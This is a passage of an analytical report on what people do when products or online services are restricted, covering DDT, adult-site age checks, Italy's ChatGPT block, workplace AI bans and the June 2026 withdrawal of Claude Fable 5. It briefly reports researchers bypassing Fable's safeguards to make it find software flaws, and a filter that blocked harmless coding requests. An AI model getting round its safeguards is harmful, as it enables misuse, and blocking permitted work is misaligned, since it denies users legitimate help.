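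Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a harmful substitution. Hansen and his co-authors considered a case in California, where a rule discouraged one solvent and some garages switched to brake cleaners containing hexane, which damaged their mechanics' nerves. This was not a trade-off if that means an unavoidable choice between two dangers, but a count of harmful substitutions should include it because the mechanics were still hurt. A water-based cleaner would have done the job, so a regulator could have prevented the harm. Graham and Wiener had this in mind when they urged regulators to look for "risk-superior" moves.

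Hansen and his colleagues made a stronger case when they checked whether the claimed harms had occurred at all. The 1972 American ban on the insecticide DDT, which many people blame for malaria deaths in poor countries, did not apply abroad and allowed exports, and mosquitoes in many places were already resistant. Scientists also later concluded that saccharin, the substitute in Whipple's sweetener example, causes bladder cancer in rats through a process that does not occur in people, so Americans who kept using it after the cyclamate ban probably took on no extra cancer risk.

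In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner similarly checked claims that governments had regulated harmless things. Of 88 alleged false alarms, they accepted only four as real, including saccharin. Both reviews show that people who collect examples to make a point often don't check them well. But the reviewers also had a position to defend, and they had to use judgement in deciding which cases were real.

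A list of restrictions that backfired, even a long and carefully checked one, can't show how often restrictions backfire, because it leaves out the total number imposed. Suppose that careful researchers confirm 30 cases. That is half of all restrictions if governments imposed 60 in the period, but only 1 per cent if they imposed 3,000. Writers also look for surprising outcomes, so a ban that works as planned rarely becomes a famous example. Hidden failures bias the count the other way, because nobody will list a harmful substitute that nobody has tested. BPS, for example, was almost untested for several years.

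A better method would be to draw a random sample from an official register, such as every pesticide whose approval a government withdrew in a given decade, and then trace what users bought instead. The researchers would have to choose the sample before they knew the outcomes. They would also need to measure how much good or harm each ban did, because a rare failure can outweigh many successes. If 99 bans each save ten lives and one leads to 10,000 deaths, only 1% of the bans backfire, but together they cause 9,010 more deaths than they prevent.

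Rascoff and Revesz raised a different objection, that analysts count the side harms of regulation and ignore its side benefits. One of their examples is the American limit on carbon monoxide from cars, which was meant to clean the air but also substantially reduced deaths from carbon monoxide poisoning. They saw no convincing reason why good side effects should be rarer than bad ones. If they are right, looking only for harm will make regulation seem worse than it is, even if each finding is accurate.

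Rascoff and Revesz thought the American system of government made this emphasis on side harms worse. A White House office reviews major regulations, and since the early 1980s it has had a reputation for trying to weaken them. Graham became its head in 2001. Companies that dislike a rule can also challenge it in court, and they have good reason to point out its side harms. Graham and Wiener had defended the emphasis on harms partly on political grounds, and agencies do have their own reasons to advertise the good their rules do. That defence makes sense for a critic of an agency, but anyone who wants to know a rule's total effect has to count both side harms and side benefits. Rascoff and Revesz did not measure how common side benefits are either, so their argument shows that the usual evidence is lopsided but not what a balanced count would find.

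### What separates the harmful cases from the others

The cases differ in how much people still wanted the banned product, how easily they could get a substitute, and how dangerous the substitute was. The first two factors largely determine the diversion ratio, and the third determines the break-even point.

| Restriction | What is known about switching | Danger of the substitute | Effect on total harm |
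|---|---|---|---|
| OxyContin made harder to crush | About 23% of users in a small survey moved to heroin | Much higher | No fall in deaths at first, probably a rise later |
| Limits on flavoured e-cigarettes | About 61% of lost daily vaping among young adults moved to smoking | Much higher | Probably worse for young adults, unclear for teenagers |
| Limits on BPA | Much receipt paper moved to BPS | Similar or unknown | Unknown |
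| Sri Lankan pesticide bans | A rise in other suicides offset at most about 5% of the fall in 2011–2015 | Lower for the pesticides that farmers used instead | Large fall |
| Phase-out of CFCs | Partly to HFCs, partly to unrelated products | Almost none for ozone, lower for the climate | Large fall |

Strong demand alone does not lead to a worse substitute. People wanted refrigerators as much after 1987 as before, but the new coolants were safer. Demand for OxyContin was dangerous because people who depend on opioids become ill when they stop, so many could not simply go without, and a deadlier drug would relieve their symptoms.

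The best evidence on access comes from Evans and colleagues, who sorted American states into four groups by whether oxycodone use and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before 2010, using heroin deaths as a sign of how easy heroin was to find. Heroin deaths accelerated most in the states where both had been high. In the other three groups, combined deaths from heroin and prescription opioids grew more slowly after the change, so the new pill may have saved lives there for a time. Among states with high oxycodone use, the difference between those with plentiful heroin and those without was unlikely to be due to chance, though it becomes less clear when the analysis includes fentanyl deaths from 2013 onwards. Where heroin was available, it was a ready substitute, as spare coal stations were in Tennessee, but dealers could expand into a new area faster than a utility can build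 a power station.

Even an almost complete switch from BPA to BPS might do little harm, because BPS may be little more dangerous than BPA, though the piglet results leave this uncertain. Switching to heroin is so dangerous that many people can die even if only a small share of users switch.

All three factors can change after the restriction begins. Refrigerant makers worked under a treaty whose members tested each new chemical and could restrict it too, so the substitutes tended to improve. Heroin dealers had no regulator and competed partly on strength and cost, and within a few years many of their customers were taking fentanyl.

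## What do people do when an online service is blocked?

When people lose access to an online service, some find a way back to it, some switch to another and some give up. The best measurements come from the United States, where age-check laws led several large adult websites to restrict access. Adults still spent about 60 per cent of their previous time on the restricted sites, moved 20 per cent to sites that ignored the laws and gave up the other 20 per cent. There is much less evidence on blocked AI services.

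### Age checks on adult websites

Louisiana began requiring age checks on pornography sites in January 2023, and 24 other states have since passed similar laws. Visitors have to prove they are at least 18, for example with a government ID. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, chose to block everyone in nearly all of those states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Both belong to a Czech company, and it was unclear whether American states could sue it.

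*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) studied what users did next. It used data from Comscore, a company that measures internet audiences by having volunteers install tracking software on their computers and phones. The data record which sites about 550,000 devices visited from 2022 to 2024 and how long each visit lasted. Comscore determines a device's location from what it knows about the owner, not from the device's internet address, so a Texan who uses a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in Canada still counts as a Texan, whereas most web traffic data would place that person in Canada.

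Because the restrictions began at different times in different states, Brown and colleagues could compare restricted states with states where Pornhub was still open. They followed browsing in each of 15 states from 16 weeks before the restriction to eight weeks after it, and compared the change with that in the open states over the same weeks. This largely removes the effects of holidays and national news stories, which would affect both groups. Before the restrictions, time spent on Pornhub had followed almost the same trend in both groups.

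Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. About 30 hours continued on the restricted sites, apparently through VPNs, 10 moved to unrestricted sites and 10 ended. The first 50 hours are no guide to how people react to a restriction, because nothing happened to those sites. The last column of this table leaves them out:

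| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Share of all time | Share of time on restricted sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on unrestricted sites | 2.29 | 49% | – |
| Continued on restricted sites | 1.41 | 30% | 59% |
| Moved to unrestricted sites | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |
| Ended | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |

The diversion ratio counts only lost use, so it is higher than 20 per cent. Restricted sites lost about 20 of the 50 hours, and 10 of those moved elsewhere, so the ratio is about 50 per cent. By the break-even rule, the laws did more harm than good among these adults only if an hour on an unrestricted site was more than twice as harmful as an hour on a restricted one.

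### How much of the remaining use was circumvention?

Comscore does not record whether a device is using a VPN, so Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on sites that should have been closed to them. On Pornhub, that time fell by 54 per cent. A little of the remaining 46 per cent may come from people reading the block notice, or from devices that Comscore's market areas place in the wrong state. But the result barely changed when the researchers dropped the areas most likely to misplace devices.

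Time spent on the other restricted sites is harder to interpret. Pornhub accounted for 1.40 of the 2.39 minutes that the average device spent on restricted sites each week. Subtracting the time that remained on Pornhub from the total implies that people kept up about 78 per cent of their time on the others. Some of these sites let in adults who prove their age, which is legal. The researchers also classified sites partly by testing them in May 2026, well after the data end, so a few may not have restricted anyone during the study.

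Pornhub had only 59 per cent of the time spent on restricted sites, by Brown and colleagues' own figures, but they call this the "vast majority" and so consider legal age checks unimportant. The 46 per cent for Pornhub is therefore a safer estimate of circumvention than the 60 per cent for all restricted sites. The diversion ratio is less sensitive to this problem, since it depends on how much time the restricted sites lost and how much the others gained.

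*Do Age Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of Google searches, found a similar drop. Searches for the largest restricted site had fallen by 51 per cent three months after the laws. Search data can't be used to estimate circumvention, because they don't distinguish people who stopped using the site from people who searched through a VPN.

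The Comscore panel's software also does not record private windows, which many people use for adult sites. Computers make up 87 per cent of the panel's devices, whereas Pornhub reports that about 92 per cent of its American visits come from mobile devices. The exact shares could therefore differ in the wider population. Still, total time on adult sites fell by 15 per cent or less in every group the researchers examined, including phone users.

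### Did the age checks make anyone safer?

The laws are meant to protect children, but the panel contains only adults, so Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence about teenagers and found conflicting signs. People aged 18 to 24, whom teenagers may resemble, reduced their use less than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them turned to VPNs. But use fell more on computers in homes with children than on those in other homes, perhaps because some of the people who stopped were children.

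Even for adults, the study measured time spent on the sites, not how harmful they were. To show that the laws moved people to something worse, researchers would have to compare the sites themselves, for example by how often each hosts videos filmed or uploaded without consent. There is some reason to suspect that the sites differ, because Pornhub had earlier removed every video from unverified uploaders after a newspaper column about child abuse material on the site. But browsing times don't show whether its rivals were more harmful, let alone twice as harmful.

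Nearly all of the diverted time went to XVideos and XNXX, and Brown and colleagues detected no shift towards the 200,000 or so adult sites outside the top 25. This is evidence against the fear that people who lose a mainstream site will drift to obscure ones. However, those two rivals were free, familiar and open to everyone, so few people had a reason to look further. If every large site had obeyed the law, more of the diverted time might have gone to obscure sites.

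### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that its developer, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train it. Access returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, and far fewer people depended on it than on AI systems now, so the episode is mainly of historical interest.

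*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) measured how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers. It used the public activity of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block began and the four after.

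Overall, the block had no significant effect on whether Italians produced code on a given day, but they resolved fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that people attach to a project. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became slightly more productive, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The evidence for the rise in accepted changes is stronger, because it remains significant after correcting for testing many outcomes at once, while the rise in output mostly does not. Perhaps early versions of ChatGPT distracted beginners or gave them faulty code that they then had to repair.

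In 2023 the same two economists reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days. Their 2024 paper supersedes that version, so the figure is no longer valid.

They also looked for signs that Italians were bypassing the block, using synthetic control, the method from the German studies, to compare Italy with other EU countries. On the first working day, searches about VPNs in Italy rose by about 52 points on Google's index of search interest, and they averaged about 21 points above normal for the week. The number of people using Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 per cent. But not everyone who searches for a VPN uses one, and neither measure shows what share of Italy's ChatGPT users returned to it.

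No one measured how many people moved to another AI tool, either. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, stayed available. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Claude and Google's Bard as alternatives, though Google had by then opened Bard only to people in the United States and Britain.

An Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN was still using OpenAI's service, with its refusals and monitoring, and so had not moved to a less safe model.

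### Bans on AI tools at work

Employers that ban AI tools mostly want to protect confidential information. Samsung banned them in 2023 after employees put source code into ChatGPT. A common objection to bans is that staff will keep using the tools in secret. The MIT researcher van der Meulen told Canadian HR Reporter that "people will find workarounds" and that the employer then has no idea what the risks are.

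The usual evidence that people use AI tools despite bans is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that the research company Gartner (2025) conducted between March and May 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. It cites this to support a wider argument that restricting AI pushes people out of channels that can be audited.

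The survey can't show how much of this use a ban causes, or how much it prevents. It counts organisations, not employees, and includes those that only suspect such use as well as those with evidence of it. A company where a ban cut the number of users from 4,000 to 40 would count towards the 69 per cent just as a company where nobody stopped would. The survey also has no comparison with the period before a ban or with employers that never imposed one. It is also unclear whether the figure covers only prohibited use, since Infosecurity Magazine described the same 69 per cent as organisations whose staff use public AI at work, without mentioning a prohibition.

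Much of this unofficial use would happen anyway. In a Gartner survey of 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in early 2026, 88 per cent of those with AI tools from their employer also used personal ones for work, according to Dynamic Business. Convenience may explain a lot of it. Harmonic Security analysed almost two million minutes of AI sessions and found signs that employees do the same kinds of task in whichever tool is open (Lagonsin, 2026, *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds*).

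Surveys of employees are more informative than surveys of their managers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study in which 44 per cent of 48,000 people admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. That figure includes people who typed confidential information into a tool they were allowed to use, so it doesn't measure how many people defy a ban.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a small interview study, describes how blind and low-vision software professionals use AI at work. Eight of them worked for companies that prohibited it, and five of those eight said they used it secretly. Three participants did so on their own laptops. These workers feared being slower than their colleagues without AI, which gave them an unusually strong reason to break the rule. The rate among other employees could be much lower.

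Danish surveys suggest that employers' rules keep some workers from using ChatGPT. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), Humlum and Vestergaard questioned 18,000 workers in 11 occupations, starting in late 2023. Workers named employer restrictions and a need for training as the main obstacles to using ChatGPT. Among those who thought it could halve the time a task took, only about 23 per cent planned to use it in the next two weeks.

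A year later, only about 6 per cent of employers in the same occupations prohibited chatbots, while 43 per cent encouraged them, according to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 per cent of workers had used one at work and 7 per cent did so daily. Where the employer encouraged them, 76 per cent had used one and 18 per cent did so daily. Not promoting chatbots is different from banning them, and workers who are keen on chatbots may choose employers that encourage their use. Still, a gap this large makes it unlikely that most employees ignore what their employer wants.

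None of these surveys follows the same employees before and after a ban. A better study would copy the design of the adult-website research and collect usage records from employees' work and personal devices at companies that introduced bans at different times.

Secret use can also be riskier than open use, which the break-even formula does not allow for. An employee who moves from a company computer to a personal laptop escapes the employer's security checks. Suppose a ban halves how often staff put company documents into a chatbot, but each remaining use is three times as likely to cause a leak. Leaks then rise by half, even though everyone is still using the same chatbot. Nobody has measured the real numbers. IBM's 2025 breach report found that breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of unauthorised AI use, but those organisations may have weaker security in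 other ways.

### Character.AI and teenagers

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. In October 2025, after several families sued over harm to their children, the company announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The change took effect in late November.

It is unclear where those teenagers went, and the service's total traffic could not show it. A fall in visits might mean that they moved to another companion app, asked a general chatbot to play the same character, or stopped. Anyone who passed as an adult would still be counted in the traffic. Tracing where they went would take records from individual teenagers' devices, and Comscore does not collect data on minors' devices.

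In December 2025, Australia banned under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, including Sunstein, 2026) reports a survey of about 2,000 Australian teenagers four months later, which found that only around 25 per cent complied. The teenagers said that roughly two thirds of their peers would have to comply before they did so themselves. A social network is much less useful to someone whose friends have left it, so each person's choice depends heavily on everyone else's. Peers' choices should matter less for a companion chatbot, which works just as well for a single user, but a teenager who is attached to one character may try harder to get back to it.

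### Circumvention, substitution and giving up compared

| Restriction | Kept using the restricted service | Moved to something else | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US age checks on adult sites | About 60% of the time spent (46% on Pornhub) | About 20% | About 20% |
| Australia's social media ban for under-16s | Most teenagers | Unclear | At most about 25% |
| Italy's block of ChatGPT | Some, judging by interest in VPNs and Tor | Unclear | Unclear |
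| Workplace bans on AI | Five of eight in one small group | Unclear | Some, judging by the Danish surveys |
| Character.AI's age limit | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Circumvention is easiest when a restriction relies on something that users can change. Pornhub identified people by their internet address, which a VPN hides, and a workplace ban is hard to enforce on an employee's own laptop. A restriction is harder to get round when an AI company ties access to a verified identity or a payment card, and a VPN is useless if the company withdraws a model from everyone. Some of the people stopped by these stricter measures will switch to a substitute instead of giving up. The share of use that moves to substitutes could therefore be higher than the 20 per cent of time that moved between adult sites.

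Where people go depends on which alternatives are still available. Adult-site users mostly went to the two largest unrestricted rivals. When a company withdraws an AI model, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users also have well-known rivals. Opening another chatbot is easier than downloading and running an open-weight model. Most ordinary users would probably switch chatbots, but someone who wants help with a crime has more reason to set up an open-weight model.

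## What did users do when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026?

Most people who lost Claude Fable 5 probably went back to an older Claude model. The best public figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where use of Anthropic's models fell by about 5 per cent between the week of the withdrawal and the last week of June. Use of GLM, a Chinese family of open-weight models with a new version out that month, grew by about six times the amount that Anthropic lost. The withdrawal probably explains less than half of GLM's growth and may explain very little of it.

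### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, released the same underlying model as two products. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stricter safeguards than Mythos 5, which was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. When Fable's filters flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. At launch, Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

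At 5.21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals away from both models, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic objected that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws.

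Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Customers could still use all its other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). All Fable users had to switch to something else or do without, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models.

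Zhipu AI, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 while Fable was unavailable. Reports give different dates because the release came in stages. Subscribers to Zhipu's paid coding service got the model on 13 June, the day after the withdrawal, and Zhipu published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, also dates the open release to 16 June. *Intelligent Chart* (gmt8press, 2026) gives 17 June, possibly because of the time difference with China. Until the weights were published, only subscribers to the coding service could try the model, according to Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched*.

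Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 before the American order, so the withdrawal was not why it built the model. The withdrawal may have affected the timing of the release, and it certainly helped Zhipu advertise the model. The company told its followers that it believed in "a different path" at a time when frontier models could suddenly become unavailable.

### The OpenRouter figures

A blog post titled *Quantitative Analysis* collected daily data from OpenRouter and added up the tokens, the fragments of text that models process, for each company. These are the shares it reports for three of the four weeks, with the change in volume that they imply:

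| Company | 2–8 June (before launch) | 9–15 June (launch and withdrawal) | 23–29 June | Change in weekly volume since the launch week (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −0.3 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +2.1 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.7 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | about 0 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −0.2 |
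| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −0.9 |
| All use, in trillions of tokens | about 24 | about 29 | about 32 | about +3 |

In the remaining week, 16–22 June, Anthropic's share was 17.7 per cent and GLM's was 4.7 per cent. According to the post, GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But the platform grew by about a tenth between the launch week and the last week of June, so a company could lose share without losing users. Anthropic's volume fell from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens.

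The table's figures count only the text that users send, not the replies. The zeros for GLM are wrong, because the post's daily data show an older model, GLM-5.1, processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. The weekly row seems to cover only GLM-5.2. Weekly use of the two models together rose by about 1.9 trillion tokens, not the 2.1 trillion in the table.

The eight companies' shares also add up to almost 100 per cent in early June, which leaves no room for well-known developers such as Alibaba and Mistral. By the end of the month, they add up to only 95 per cent. If the method changed in between, Anthropic may have lost closer to two percentage points of share than three.

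No published study appears to have repeated the calculation, but some of the data can be checked. GLM-5.2's weekly volume matches its daily figures. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the launch week came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi, which fits the table. The data are good enough for rough calculations, though a difference of one percentage point means little.

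### How much of GLM's growth could the withdrawal explain?

Dividing GLM's gain by Anthropic's fall gives a diversion ratio of about 600 per cent. As with the snack machines, where the first estimates added up to 300 per cent, something else must have been going on. But the fall in Anthropic's volume is not quite the right number to divide by. The lost use is the gap between Anthropic's actual use and what it would have been if Fable had stayed, which depends on the baseline:

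| Assumed use of Anthropic's models on 23–29 June if Fable had stayed | Lost use (trillion tokens) | Most of GLM's gain this could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Same volume as before the launch (4.6 trillion) | none | 0% |
| Same volume as in the launch week (5.95 trillion) | 0.3 | 17% |
| Same share as before the launch (19.1%) | 0.5 | 25% |
| Same share as in the launch week (20.7%) | 1.0 | 51% |
| Launch-week share, adjusted for the days without Fable (about 22%) | 1.4 | 73% |

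The last row adjusts for Fable being available for only about half of its launch week. If Fable caused all of Anthropic's rise from 19.1 to 20.7 per cent, a full week might have brought the share to about 22 per cent. That is probably too high, since some people try a new model for a few days and then drop it. The first row is too low, because the platform was growing fast and Anthropic would very likely have grown with it.

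The percentages in the last column are upper limits, because they assume that every lost token went to GLM. But between the launch week and the last week of June, Xiaomi also gained about 0.7 trillion tokens a week and OpenAI about 0.6 trillion. If Anthropic lost 1.0 trillion, and this went to GLM, Xiaomi and OpenAI in proportion to their growth, the withdrawal accounts for about 30 per cent of GLM's gain. If the lost tokens instead spread across all other companies in proportion to their size, the share is only about 4 per cent.

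OpenAI's gain alone was larger than the 0.3 trillion fall in Anthropic's volume. The weekly totals are therefore consistent with everyone who left Anthropic having moved to OpenAI, another American company with its own safeguards.

GLM's new use could also have come from companies that nobody had restricted. MiniMax's volume fell by about 0.9 trillion tokens a week over the same period, nearly three times Anthropic's fall, and Tencent's fell by about 0.4 trillion. Their models are much closer to GLM-5.2 in price than Fable is. The Chinese companies in the table had a combined share of 67 per cent before Fable's launch and 66 per cent at the end of June. Some companies missing from the table may also be Chinese, so the true share could have risen a little, but the table shows no large move from American to Chinese models that month. Much of the change may have been among the Chinese companies.

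The daily figures are more informative than the weekly ones, because GLM-5.2 did not reach OpenRouter until four days after Fable disappeared:

| Date | GLM tokens (billion) | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2–12 June, daily average | about 63 | Fable 5 launched on 9 June |
| Saturday 13 June | 42 | Fable 5 gone |
| Sunday 14 June | 36 | |
| Monday 15 June | 50 | First working day without Fable 5 |
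| Tuesday 16 June | 262 | GLM-5.2's open release |
| Wednesday 17 June | 600 | |
| Friday 19 June | 332 | |
| 22–30 June, daily average | about 330 | |

GLM use was below its usual level on Monday 15 June, when it should have risen if losing Fable had been enough to send many developers there. It jumped when the new model arrived, which suggests that the launch started the growth. The withdrawal could still have made that jump larger. GLM-5.1 was a poor replacement for Fable, so some people may have used another model for a few days until something better came out. Others may have subscribed over the weekend to Zhipu's own coding service, whose use would not appear in OpenRouter's data.

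The jump itself is partly unexplained. On 16 and 17 June, most of GLM's traffic went to the older GLM-5.1, whose use then collapsed within two days. Developers may have been trying it by hand, or software may have sent requests to it while the new model was still being set up. The records used in *Quantitative Analysis* can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Could a small loss for Anthropic be a large gain for GLM?

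All these calculations count at most one token gained by GLM for each token lost by Claude. That limit may be too low, because GLM's tokens were much cheaper. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Most providers on OpenRouter charged $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2, according to Willison. At those prices, the money spent on 0.3 trillion Fable input tokens would buy more than 2 trillion from GLM, enough to account for GLM's whole gain.

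This would require developers to keep spending the same amount and run about seven times as much work. Some evidence suggests that cheaper models attract more use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one, so a price cut leaves total spending about the same or slightly higher. They call the estimate preliminary. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, but finds that hobbyists and some developers are very sensitive to cost.

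Moving an existing job from Claude to GLM does not take seven times as many tokens. *Quantitative Analysis* gives about 42,000 tokens for a typical task on GLM-5.2 and 41,000 on Opus 4.8. The extra tokens would have to come from new work that was not worth doing at Claude's prices. GLM's low price would have attracted much of that work even if Fable had stayed on sale, so it is hard to attribute to the withdrawal. But the possibility of new work is a good reason not to treat any row of the baseline table as a strict limit.

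### Why GLM-5.2 would have grown anyway

GLM-5.2 was both cheap and capable. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but found its safeguards mixed. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 came third, behind Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, on a test of producing business documents such as spreadsheets and presentations. It scored slightly higher than both on a test of training other AI models.

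A launch like this can draw a lot of use even when no competing model has been withdrawn. In September 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, which processed 8 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in less than a week, according to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026). The platform had grown since June, and this figure includes replies as well as inputs. DeepSeek was also better known than Zhipu. Even so, V4.1 Flash reached a larger share of the platform in its first days than GLM-5.2 had two weeks after Fable's withdrawal.

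Zhipu's share price rose by more than 30 per cent on Monday 15 June. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute as saying that the market had "immediately understood the opening" for Zhipu. She may be right, but investors had learned of the withdrawal and of GLM-5.2 over the same weekend, so nobody can tell from the price how much each contributed to the rise.

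Chinese models had also been gaining for a year. Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, accounted for about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, according to research cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By mid-April 2026, before Fable 5 existed, the share of Chinese developers of open-weight models had grown from almost nothing to more than half of the tokens tracked in Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), while total use had grown elevenfold.

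Users who talked to reporters about switching mostly gave ordinary commercial reasons. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said in July that he had used GLM-5.2 for routine work such as his calendar and email, then moved many daily tasks to another Chinese model, Kimi K3, because it seemed "snappier". An executive in North Carolina said most people did not need Fable and only wanted something good enough. These interviews, in AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), show that some people would have had reason to switch while Fable was on sale, but not how common such choices were, because they come from people who had chosen Chinese models.

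### Where Fable's users probably went

Earlier evidence suggests that many users move between models from the same company. Fradkin's OpenRouter study, described earlier, found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in early 2025, it drew use mainly from Claude 3.5, not from rivals. Other releases in the study attracted new users instead. If Fable 5 drew use from Opus 4.8 in the same way, the easiest response to losing it was to return to Opus, which developers had been using three days before.

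This fits the small fall in Anthropic's volume. It also changes the diversion ratio, because the restricted product was Fable, not every Claude model. Suppose Fable would have processed 3 trillion tokens in the last week of June, and Anthropic's total volume fell by 1 trillion because of the withdrawal. Two thirds of Fable's lost use would then have stayed with Anthropic. Assuming users replaced each Fable token with one token from another model, the diversion ratio for GLM could be at most a third, even if everyone who left Anthropic chose GLM.

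Fradkin also found that many applications use several models at once, which economists call multihoming. If such an application loses one model, it may only need to send more work to another it already uses. Demirer and colleagues later found that the share of firms using more than one model had grown, but that most still relied mainly on one. They think many of the other models were only being tried out. A firm that relied mainly on Opus would have had little to change when Fable was withdrawn.

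Users who returned to Opus may not have lost much. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the loss and return of Fable 5 as a natural experiment on people who write software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code records the model's name by default, which made it possible to match each change to the model that produced it. If the result in the paper's title holds for Fable, many developers had little practical reason to leave Anthropic over the withdrawal. But the study covers only work done with Claude Code, so it doesn't show how many people left for another tool.

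There is less evidence about chatbot subscribers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent. Thirty would keep their plan, 15 would choose a cheaper one from the same company, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. The sample is small, people often do not do what they predict in surveys, and responses to a price rise are only a rough guide to responses to a withdrawal.

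Fable had been on sale for only about three days, which limits how much anyone can learn from its withdrawal. The research firm Forrester pointed out that few businesses could have built it deeply into their systems in that time. Losing a model that thousands of companies had relied on for a year would disrupt far more work, and those companies might look harder for a supplier that could not take the model away. But they would also have put more time into one company's tools and have more to lose by leaving.

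OpenRouter could answer much of this with its own records. It would need to compare the models that accounts which used Fable between 9 and 12 June turned to over the next eighteen days with those used by similar accounts that had never tried Fable. This would be close to the analysis that the Comscore panel made possible for adult websites.

### After Fable came back

The return of Fable 5 on 1 July is another rough test. GLM's use should have fallen then if Fable's absence had been keeping it high, but there is no sign that it did. GLM-5.2 was processing about 570 billion tokens a day by late summer, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, up from about 300 billion in late June. That was about 7 per cent of the platform's total, almost the same share as before Fable returned. The June data leave out the models' replies, so the comparison is not exact.

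Some of the people who switched in June may never have switched back. A team that has connected GLM-5.2 and found it adequate has little reason to return to a model that costs about ten times as much. Fable was also less convenient when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. Most subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, and after that they had to pay extra to use it. Drew Breunig, a writer whom Willison quoted in August, thought developers began to divide their work among models because Fable was incredible but very expensive, and Opus and several rivals were good enough for most code.

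Use of Chinese models kept growing, and Sacra estimates that it was about seven times as high in August as in March. In July the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese. According to *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026), a commentary by an investor, Chinese models handled 58 per cent of the tokens processed by American firms on the platform. The four leading American laboratories had 23 per cent of all traffic in July, but use of their models was still rising, according to the financial-markets paper. In a market growing this quickly, a laboratory's share can fall because new work goes to cheaper models, even if no one moves existing work.

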